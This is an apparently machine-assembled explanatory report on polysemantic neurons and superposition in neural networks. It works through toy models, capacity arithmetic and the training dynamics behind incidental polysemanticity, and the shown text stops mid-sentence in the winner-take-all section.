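# Polysemantic Neurons: Compression of Features or Byproduct of Training

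## What is a polysemantic neuron?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated features of the input, such as cat faces and car fronts. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The distinction comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies the weights and internal signals of trained networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Polysemantic neurons make this much harder. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately. Why such neurons form is unsettled. One explanation is that networks compress many features into few neurons, and another is that the sharing is a byproduct of chance in training.

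### Neurons, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. The simplest common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. A layer of m neurons turns every input into a list of m numbers, called the input's activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

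A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog", but the term is hard to define more precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered and people have not. The paper uses the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and describes it as slightly circular. This definition also reflects a hope that a network with more neurons would represent the meanings of a polysemantic neuron separately. That hope fits best with the view that neurons become polysemantic because the network has too few of them.

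Features need not coincide with neurons. On the hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues adopt, each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the layer's space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the value fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … 

Language models represent words as vectors called word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. If features are directions, a neuron is monosemantic when one feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has a component along that axis.

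### Documented cases

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017) synthesised images that excite this unit by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. With an added term that rewards variety among the images, the procedure produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues did not think the unit was detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share, because the images contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

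Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, trace the first explicit reports of polysemantic neurons in image classifiers to 2016 and 2017, and note that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity. They add two cases of their own. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles, and maybe boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

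People found these cases by looking at examples. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used such examples to compute a score. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer of several ResNets, a family of image classifiers, they collected the 100 test images that activated it most and cropped each to the part that mattered for the activation. They then used CLIP, a model that places images with similar content close together, to turn the crops into vectors, and split those vectors into two clusters. The score is the average distance between images in different clusters minus the average distance between images in the same cluster. In ResNet-50, units 1929 and 1506 came out as polysemantic, while unit 1498 responds to lines and unit 712 to coral structure. Some polysemantic units separate into meanings as different as lipstick and boar, while others separate into white spots on dark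 round objects and white spots on bird wings, which may not be two features at all. The clustering step always returns two groups, so the score measures the degree of polysemanticity, and somebody still has to decide how far apart two meanings must be to count as unrelated.

More neurons count as polysemantic under looser criteria. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. On the IMDB data set, which has two classes, the two sets of GPT-2 neurons overlap by more than 60%. This does not show that 60% of the salient neurons hold unrelated features, because two random sets of that size would overlap by 30%, and some neurons may be highly active on nearly any text. Shared words can also make a neuron look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate an apparently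 polysemantic language-model neuron often share a word form. For example, a neuron that fires on "bank" in both the river and the financial sense may only be detecting the word.

### Superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons, while superposition is the claim that a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. People often use the two words interchangeably, partly because researchers coined "superposition" to explain polysemanticity.

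Olah and colleagues used the term for neurons they saw in InceptionV1. One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of having another clean car neuron. Because the network had a pure car neuron and then mixed the feature with others, they took polysemantic neurons to be "in some sense, deliberate", and they supposed that the mixing frees neurons for more important tasks. They observed the mixing but inferred that it saves neurons, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that inference is justified.

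The directions have to overlap because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A plane, for example, has room for only two. If three unit-length directions are placed in it 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −½. Projecting the activation vector onto the first feature's direction then gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The last two terms are interference, which is error in reading one feature that comes from others whose directions overlap with it. If all three features are present with equal strength, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, exactly as if none were present.

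Superposition implies polysemanticity by counting. If a layer has more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to at least two features. Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, and the smallest counterexample needs only two features and two neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it to explain why they define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. If feature 1 lies along the axis of neuron A and feature 2 along the axis of neuron B, each neuron is monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons polysemantic without creating superposition.

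| Features present | Neurons A and B before rotation | Neurons A and B after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Only feature 2 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who studied either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. But w₁ and w₂ are still perpendicular, so projecting the activation vector onto w₁ recovers f₁ exactly, and projecting it onto w₂ recovers f₂. Rotating back restores the original code. The layer compresses nothing, because it represents two features in two dimensions.

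Elhage and colleagues say that a linear representation exhibits superposition when the matrix WᵀW, which holds the inner products of all pairs of feature directions, has no inverse. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder can recover every feature to within a set tolerance. Two features stored at opposite ends of one axis (an antipodal pair) can satisfy both definitions even in a layer with a thousand idle neurons, where they don't need to share an axis. In this report, superposition also requires more features than dimensions.

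### Privileged bases

The rotation in the example changes what every neuron responds to but loses no information, so why does it matter which neuron represents a feature?

In some layers the axes are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a feature, such as "royal" in a word embedding. If a layer's output goes straight into another weighted sum, rotating its activations and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that follow leaves the model's output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a non-privileged basis, and they give word embeddings and the transformer's residual stream (the running sum that a language model's layers read from and add to) as examples. They reserve the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, where something in the design makes the axes special.

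Training usually has a reason to align features with neurons when a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU, for example, leaves the unrotated code in the table above unchanged, because that code's entries are all positive or zero. In the rotated code, features 1 and 2 together give (0, 1.41). Feature 2 alone at twice the strength gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41). The next layer therefore receives the same values for two different inputs. Without the ReLU, the rotation would lose no information.

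A penalty can also privilege the axes. The L1 penalty, a training loss term proportional to the sum of absolute activations, is 1 for feature 1 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so it favours giving each feature a single neuron. This penalty is central to the second account of polysemanticity.

Neither kind of pressure guarantees that features align with neurons. In the ReLU example the damage occurs only when both features are present. When one is present alone, the next layer can still recover both values from the rotated code: f₁ is 1.41 times A, and f₂ is 1.41 times the difference B − A. If each feature appears in one input out of a hundred, independently of the other, both appear together in one input out of ten thousand, and the training signal from such rare inputs may be too weak to matter against everything else that changes the weights. Evidence from real networks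 is consistent with a real but partial pull towards the neurons. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in a layer often seem interpretable, though less often than the neurons do.

### Polysemantic without superposition

The rotated pair shows the first way a neuron can be polysemantic in a layer with enough dimensions for all its features. The features are perpendicular to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call this the trivial scenario and note that it can also happen in a privileged basis. Sometimes the computation favours it. A network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can use the identity xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², with ReLU neurons approximating each square piece by piece. Some neurons then respond when either x or y is large, and look polysemantic if x and y are taken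 as the features. One could fairly argue that the features are instead x + y and x − y, and that the neurons look polysemantic only because the observer chose the wrong features.

A second way is for the network to represent features nonlinearly, so that an activation's meaning depends on more than its direction. If a neuron's low activations represented one property and its high activations another, it would be polysemantic even if no feature directions overlapped. Black and colleagues offer evidence that strength can matter in this way. When they scaled up the activations in a layer of InceptionV1 without changing their direction, the network's classification changed from cougar to cheetah. This shows that later layers respond to strength as well as direction. It is weaker evidence that the network stores separate features at separate strengths, because cougars and cheetahs are similar,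 and scaling may push activations outside the range the network otherwise produces. Elhage and colleagues expect nonlinear representations to be inefficient in general, because the next layer cannot read them in a single step.

The third possibility is that the neurons do not represent features. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and a network could memorise 1,024 unrelated items by giving each an arbitrary combination, much as a computer assigns memory addresses. Each neuron would then be on for half the items, which would have nothing in common. Each combination could be called a feature, which would put the layer in superposition, but the word "feature" would then explain very little. Theorists use similar codes to prove what small networks can express in principle. These constructions often rely on extremely precise weights, so it is doubtful that ordinary training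 would find them.

Bereska and Gavves list the hypothesis that noise during training can also make neurons polysemantic. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. This would encourage the network to spread a feature redundantly over several neurons, some of which would end up carrying other features as well.

### The two accounts

According to Elhage and colleagues, polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network with more useful features than dimensions (called capacity pressure) stores the extra features along overlapping directions. Most features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere, and representing them all with some error gives a lower loss than dropping the ones that do not fit.

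Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. When weights are initialised randomly, the same neuron sometimes starts with the strongest weights for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

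Elhage and colleagues offer superposition as one explanation of polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes polysemanticity that arises as a byproduct of training as a "second and non-mutually exclusive origin story". A single layer could contain neurons of both origins.

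## When does packing features into shared dimensions lower the loss?

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, so sharing dimensions lowers the loss only if this interference adds less to the loss than leaving features out would. Elhage and colleagues studied this tradeoff in a network small enough to solve partly by hand.

### The toy model

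The network receives a list x of n feature values and has to reproduce it from a narrower layer h with only m dimensions. The researchers generate the feature values themselves, so nobody has to guess what the features are. Each value xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

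Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i in the narrow layer. To read the feature back, the network projects h onto wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ, and applies the ReLU. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the columns, close to 1 for a feature the network represents and close to 0 for one it does not. The off-diagonal entries determine the interference between features.

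Training adjusts W and b to lower the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. A network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, gains more from detecting floppy ears than from detecting most other things.

The toy model has capacity pressure by construction, because m is smaller than n. If m were at least n, W could give every feature its own perpendicular direction of length 1. WᵀW would then be the identity matrix and the loss would be zero, so sharing dimensions could not lower it. The toy model can therefore show how a layer behaves under capacity pressure, but not that layers in real networks are under such pressure.

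### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. Shi and colleagues simplify it further by letting each feature independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Suppose both features are equally important. The network can use W = (1, 0), which stores feature 1 perfectly and drops feature 2, or W = (1, −1), which stores both as an antipodal pair. With the antipodal pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2.

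| Features present | Probability | h for the antipodal pair | Outputs of the antipodal pair | Squared error of the antipodal pair | Squared error of dropping feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The antipodal pair errs only when both features occur, so its expected squared error is 2p². Dropping feature 2 gives a squared error of 1 whenever that feature occurs, so the expected error is p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping. Sharing has the lower loss when 2p² < p, which holds when p < ½.

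Shi and colleagues note that a network that ignores feature 2 can output the feature's average value p instead of zero. This lowers the expected error of dropping the feature to p(1 − p), and 2p² is below that only if p < ⅓. But the antipodal pair can use its biases too. When h = 0, either both features are present or neither is, and the probability that both are is q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If both directions have a squared length of 1 − q and both biases equal q, the network outputs q for each feature when h = 0 and gets every single-feature input exactly right. Its expected error becomes 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is lower than p(1 − p) for every p below ½ and equal to it at ½. The better option therefore still changes at p = ½ when both use their biases well.

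Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension gives no lower loss than dropping one feature. If the outputs are simply h and −h, feature 2 on its own produces an output of −1 for feature 1, so a single active feature causes an error. The expected error of the antipodal pair rises to 2p, twice the error from dropping a feature and guessing zero. Scaling the outputs down helps, but Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p), so the total error for the pair is also p(1 − p), the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its average.

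Elhage and colleagues adapt a formula for linear networks that extends this to any number of independent features. Up to scale, the loss of the linear network is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum on the left, called feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features. The sum on the right is interference, and because it squares the inner products, a negative overlap raises the loss as much as a positive one. With equal importances of 1, storing two features as an antipodal pair gives a loss of 0 + 2, while dropping one of them gives 1 + 0. With the ReLU restored, zero biases, and inputs that have exactly one feature present at value 1, the interference sum becomes Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, and the antipodal pair's loss is 0. Inputs with several features still cause errors, but as S approaches 1, almost every input that contains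 any feature contains only one.

### Rarity and importance

Features that differ in importance add a third possibility, which is to give the dimension to the more important one. Suppose feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance I, and the network guesses zero for a dropped feature. Sharing costs p²(1 + I), dropping feature 2 costs pI, and dropping feature 1 costs p. Sharing is the cheapest option when

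p/(1 − p) < I < (1 − p)/p

At p = 0.05, the network should have the two features share a dimension unless one is more than 19 times as important as the other. At p = 0.25 the limit is 3 times, and at p = 0.5 they should share only if they are equally important.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions for their own features, whose values vary between 0 and 1. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, threw out the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. They then calculated which of W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) had the lowest loss for each combination. The trained and calculated maps, which they call phase diagrams, agree on the main pattern. When features are common, the network represents only the more important one, but when they are rare, both share the dimension across a broad region of the map. The boundaries are sharp because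 the best option changes abruptly where the loss curves of two options cross. They found similar regions with three features in two dimensions, where the network can pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair those two and give the extra feature its own dimension.

A calculated map of this kind covers only the options included in the calculation. Shi and colleagues recount that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the toy-model paper, worked out the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without biases and reported another regime. When both features are common and important, their weights can both end up near 0.71, which merges the features into one direction with the same sign. A more general proof has to bound the loss for every possible W. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) derive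 upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are very sparse. Their results cover power activation functions.

### Pentagons and other arrangements

With more than one dimension, features can share dimensions without forming antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of varying importance, with two dimensions to store them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At S = 0.8 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At S = 0.9 it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

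The pentagon fits in an extra feature but creates positive interference, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and have an inner product of −0.81. If one feature is present at value 1, the five projections are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, and the ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero. To remove the 0.31s as well, the network can lengthen every direction to a squared length of 1.45 and set every bias to −0.45, which makes the outputs 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But this shrinks weak features, so a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions, which seems a sensible compromise for features whose values vary.

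Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, examine how many features can be present before this kind of readout fails. They restrict feature values to 0 and 1 and ask only whether ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the features that are present. In one example, they store 50 features in 25 dimensions, using directions whose pairwise inner products are all 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are present, the projection can be as high as k/7 for an absent feature and as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7 for a present one, so a single threshold is guaranteed to separate them only if k is at most 3. But the interference often cancels, and the same directions correctly recover an example with six features present. More generally, they prove that suitable directions in d dimensions recover every set of up to roughly √d features. For randomly chosen sets the number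 is much larger, on the order of d/log n for n features, so the worst case is a poor guide to the average loss.

Correlations between features change how the network arranges them. When Elhage and colleagues made features occur together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions, or placed them side by side if there was no room. When features never occurred together, it tended to give them opposite directions, which adds no loss because the two are never active at once. If two features always occurred together and there was only room for one, the network stored their average direction and lost the difference.

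Correlation also provides an exception to the result that linear decoders gain nothing from sharing dimensions. If many features rise and fall together, a few numbers carry information about all of them, and the overlap between their directions can help to reconstruct each one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged its correlated features in a circle, as would principal component analysis, the standard linear method for finding the directions along which data vary most. With six or more dimensions, the network switched to antipodal pairs, and as the width approached the number of features, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others.

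### Feature capacity

A pentagon gives each feature less room than an antipodal pair does, and it helps to have a number for this. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself, whose term is ‖wᵢ‖⁴, so a feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In an antipodal pair of unit length, the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has a capacity of ½. The capacities of all features add up to at most m, so we can treat each as a fraction of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues had already used capacity under the name "dimensionality".

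| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The capacities clustered at the shared fractions in the table, and the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near ½ over a wide range of sparsity. The 30 dimensions split into small perpendicular subspaces, each with its own arrangement of features, so a feature interfered with only a few others. The researchers thought this was in some ways "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of the toy model.

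Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) explain some of this regularity in *Spectral Superposition*. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and m dimensions, where m ranged from 16 to 512, and found that the capacities nearly always added up to about m. The match was a little looser for very sparse features. They also proved that if the sum is exactly m, the features must divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within each group the directions form a tight frame, meaning that their squared lengths are spread evenly over the subspace. Regular polygons, tetrahedra and the square antiprism are all tight frames. So far, they have tested only toy models to see whether networks use their full capacity.

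Several arrangements can use a layer's full capacity, so the theorem doesn't determine which one a network should use. In two dimensions, five features in a pentagon use a capacity of 5 × 2/5 = 2, two antipodal pairs use 4 × ½ = 2, and two perpendicular features also use 2. Choosing between them requires comparing their losses.

### Dedicate, share or ignore

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total to be divided among features to minimize the loss. Suppose two features each have a fraction of a dimension, and a little more capacity would lower the loss more for feature 1 than for feature 2. Moving capacity from feature 2 to feature 1 would then lower the total loss, so the allocation is not optimal. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal benefit from extra capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is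 still at least that high when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero.

If each extra unit of capacity given to a feature lowers the loss less than the one before, it makes sense to spread capacity across features, so some may share dimensions. If each extra unit lowers the loss more, the network should give every feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

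To calculate when each case applies, Scherlis and colleagues use a network that computes something simple instead of storing its input. The target is the weighted sum of squares Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis k is the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The expected loss works out to

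(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum on the left again penalises features that the network doesn't represent fully. The interference on the right comes from products such as x₁x₂, which appear when a neuron squares a sum of two features but aren't in the target. Higher kurtosis increases the loss from neglecting a feature but doesn't change the loss from interference.

With two features of importance 1 and a single neuron, giving the neuron to one feature results in a loss of k − 1. If both features share it with squared weight s, the loss is 2(k − 1)(s − 1)² + 4s². This is lowest at s = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it equals 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when 4/(k + 1) < 1, or k > 3, and the two losses are equal at k = 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds in this model for any number of features and neurons.

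Sparsity matters here because it raises kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then takes a uniformly random value from an interval centred on zero, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p. This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6, and reaches 36 at p = 0.05. Suppose a network has three neurons and six features with a kurtosis of 36, and five of the features have importance 1. According to the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, the sixth feature gets a full neuron's worth of capacity if its importance is above about 2.3, and none if its importance is below about 0.09. Between those limits, it shares dimensions with other features. At a kurtosis of exactly 3, both limits are 1, so there is no range of importance that leads to sharing.

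The threshold of 3 is specific to this quadratic loss. The threshold in the storage example above is p = ½, and other networks will have others. The broader pattern seems more robust, because Scherlis and colleagues also found it in versions they trained with ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed relative of the ReLU). These networks switched sharply between ignoring a feature and giving it a dedicated dimension at low kurtosis, and had a region where features shared dimensions at high kurtosis. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the storage network of Elhage and colleagues with six features and three dimensions, it kept features in superposition even if one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which their own network didn't do. Capacities in large parts of the storage network's phase diagram also stayed close to ½, the value for antipodal pairs, whereas capacity in the quadratic network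 changed smoothly.

### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

The argument so far has been about dimensions, but polysemanticity is a property of neurons. The narrow layer of the basic toy model has no nonlinearity, so it has no privileged basis. An antipodal pair could lie along one neuron's axis, making that neuron respond to two features, or at an angle, involving many neurons. Scherlis and colleagues point out that the arrangement of features limits how few features each neuron can respond to. If the features split into small perpendicular groups, some rotation of the layer gives every neuron only a few features. Their quadratic network instead puts all its shared features into one large group, so its neurons mix many features however the layer is rotated.

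To study neurons directly, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the narrow layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). A single neuron can then no longer store an antipodal pair, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and the feature with the negative weight disappears. Two neurons can still store three features. For example, suppose feature A has weights (1, 1), feature B has weights (1, −1) and feature C has weights (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the activations form a binary code, with (1, 1) for A alone, (1, 0) for B alone and (0, 1) for C alone. With a bias of −1 for A and 0 for the others, the network reconstructs each one exactly.

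Features that occur together cause more error here than in an antipodal pair. If B and C occur together, their weights cancel and the network outputs nothing. If A and B occur together, the network outputs B at twice its true value. For features that equal 1 with probability p, the expected squared error is 4p² − 2p³, compared with p for dropping one feature and always outputting zero for it. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss when p is below about 0.29. A nonlinearity on the neurons makes sharing less useful than in the basic model, but sharing still lowers the loss for rare features.

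In their experiment, Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. The solutions with the lowest loss changed as the features became rarer:

| Probability that a feature is present (1 − S) | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
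| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two polysemantic neurons in the second row use the binary code above for three features, while the three most important features each have their own neuron. In the last row, each feature corresponds to a different pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. If features differ in importance and a layer is too narrow for all of them, we would therefore expect it to contain both clean and polysemantic neurons, as people see in image classifiers.

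The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the hidden ReLU serves no useful purpose in this network. It only restricts what the neurons can store, and training removes this restriction where possible. When the researchers gave the neurons biases, the biases all became positive during training, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The researchers considered this a significant weakness of the model and then studied networks that need the ReLU to compute their output.

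### What training finds

All these calculations identify the weights with the lowest loss, but training doesn't always find them. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for each row of the neuron experiment's table and showed the one with the lowest loss. They say that typical runs were often similar, but the neat progression in the table comes from the best solutions. They also had to fit each network in the two-dimensional experiments several times, because gradient descent (repeatedly changing the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) has trouble moving from one arrangement to another. In one of these experiments, they stored five features and made one of them steadily rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Some networks still ended up in the arrangement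 with the higher loss.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proves that, in the toy model with two dimensions, regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. This holds even if the network has more features than the polygon has corners. The leftover features then have zero length and negative biases, and each adds a fixed amount to the loss. From such a polygon, no small change to the weights and biases lowers the loss, so gradient descent that has settled there has no slope to follow toward storing the leftover features.

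Larger networks sometimes escape from worse arrangements. With many equally important features, Elhage and colleagues saw the loss drop suddenly when individual features jumped from one capacity to another during training. A network's final arrangement can therefore depend on where it starts and how long it trains, as well as on which arrangement is best.

Rotating all the feature directions together in the basic toy model changes neither WᵀW nor the loss. The clean, aligned code and the polysemantic, rotated code from the earlier two-neuron example therefore both reach zero loss, and minimising the loss cannot favour either one. Which one the network learns depends on its initial weights and the details of training.

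## How can features share a neuron when there is room for all of them?

Random starting weights can cause two features to share a neuron while other neurons go unused. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) worked out how this happens in a small network, and how often to expect it, in *Incidental polysemanticity*. The workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* followed in 2024.

By chance, one neuron starts out responding to a feature slightly more strongly than the others do. Training amplifies this difference, and if something also pushes most activations to zero, that neuron becomes the only one that represents the feature. A neuron that happens to start with the strongest response to both dogs and airplanes can therefore end up representing both.

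### The model

Like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the network passes a list x of n feature values through m hidden neurons and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wᵀx

x′ = ReLU(Wh) = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Here W has one row per feature, whereas in the toy model it had one column per feature. Row wᵢ, which Lecomte and colleagues call the encoding of feature i, holds the weights between feature i and each of the m neurons. The network has no biases, and the hidden neurons have no nonlinearity.

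Unlike in the toy model, there are at least as many neurons (m) as features (n), so every feature could have its own neuron. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

When the input contains only feature i, the hidden activations are wᵢ. The output for feature i is ‖wᵢ‖², and the output for any other feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ). The network therefore rebuilds every such input perfectly if all encodings have length 1 and the angle between any two is at least 90 degrees.

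Many sets of weights meet these conditions. With two features and two neurons, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) work, and so do w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0), which put both features on the first neuron and leave the second unused. Both solutions reconstruct the input exactly and have the same L1 penalty. Each neuron can hold one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so two neurons have four places. Two features can fill these places in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, 4 of which put both features on one neuron. The loss is the same for all 12, so sharing a neuron has no advantage, and only the course of training can determine which arrangement the network reaches.

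### Three forces on each encoding

The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖wᵢ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in wᵢ. Gradient descent changes each encoding according to

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

This leaves out a constant factor of 4, which only rescales λ and the training time t.

The feature benefit term, (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)wᵢ, lengthens the encoding wᵢ until its squared length reaches 1. It multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so large weights gain more. Interference pushes wᵢ away from every other encoding within 90 degrees of it. Regularisation, which comes from the L1 penalty, moves every nonzero weight towards zero at speed λ, whatever its size.

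### Winner-take-all

Without interference, each encoding develops independently of the others. A nonzero weight wᵢₖ between feature i and neuron k then changes according to

d|wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)(|wᵢₖ| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow, and smaller ones shrink. A weight that reaches zero stays there, because the feature benefit is proportional to the weight and the penalty pushes it toward zero.

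Subtracting one neuron's equation from another's cancels λ. The gap between their two weights grows at a rate proportional to its size, so their order never changes. The neuron that starts with the largest weight therefore stays ahead, in a winner-take-all dynamic.

The threshold rises as training goes on. The encodings start with random weights whose standard deviation is around 1/√m, which gives them a length that doesn't depend on m. Feature benefit first lengthens each encoding quickly, until it nearly balances the penalty. At that point

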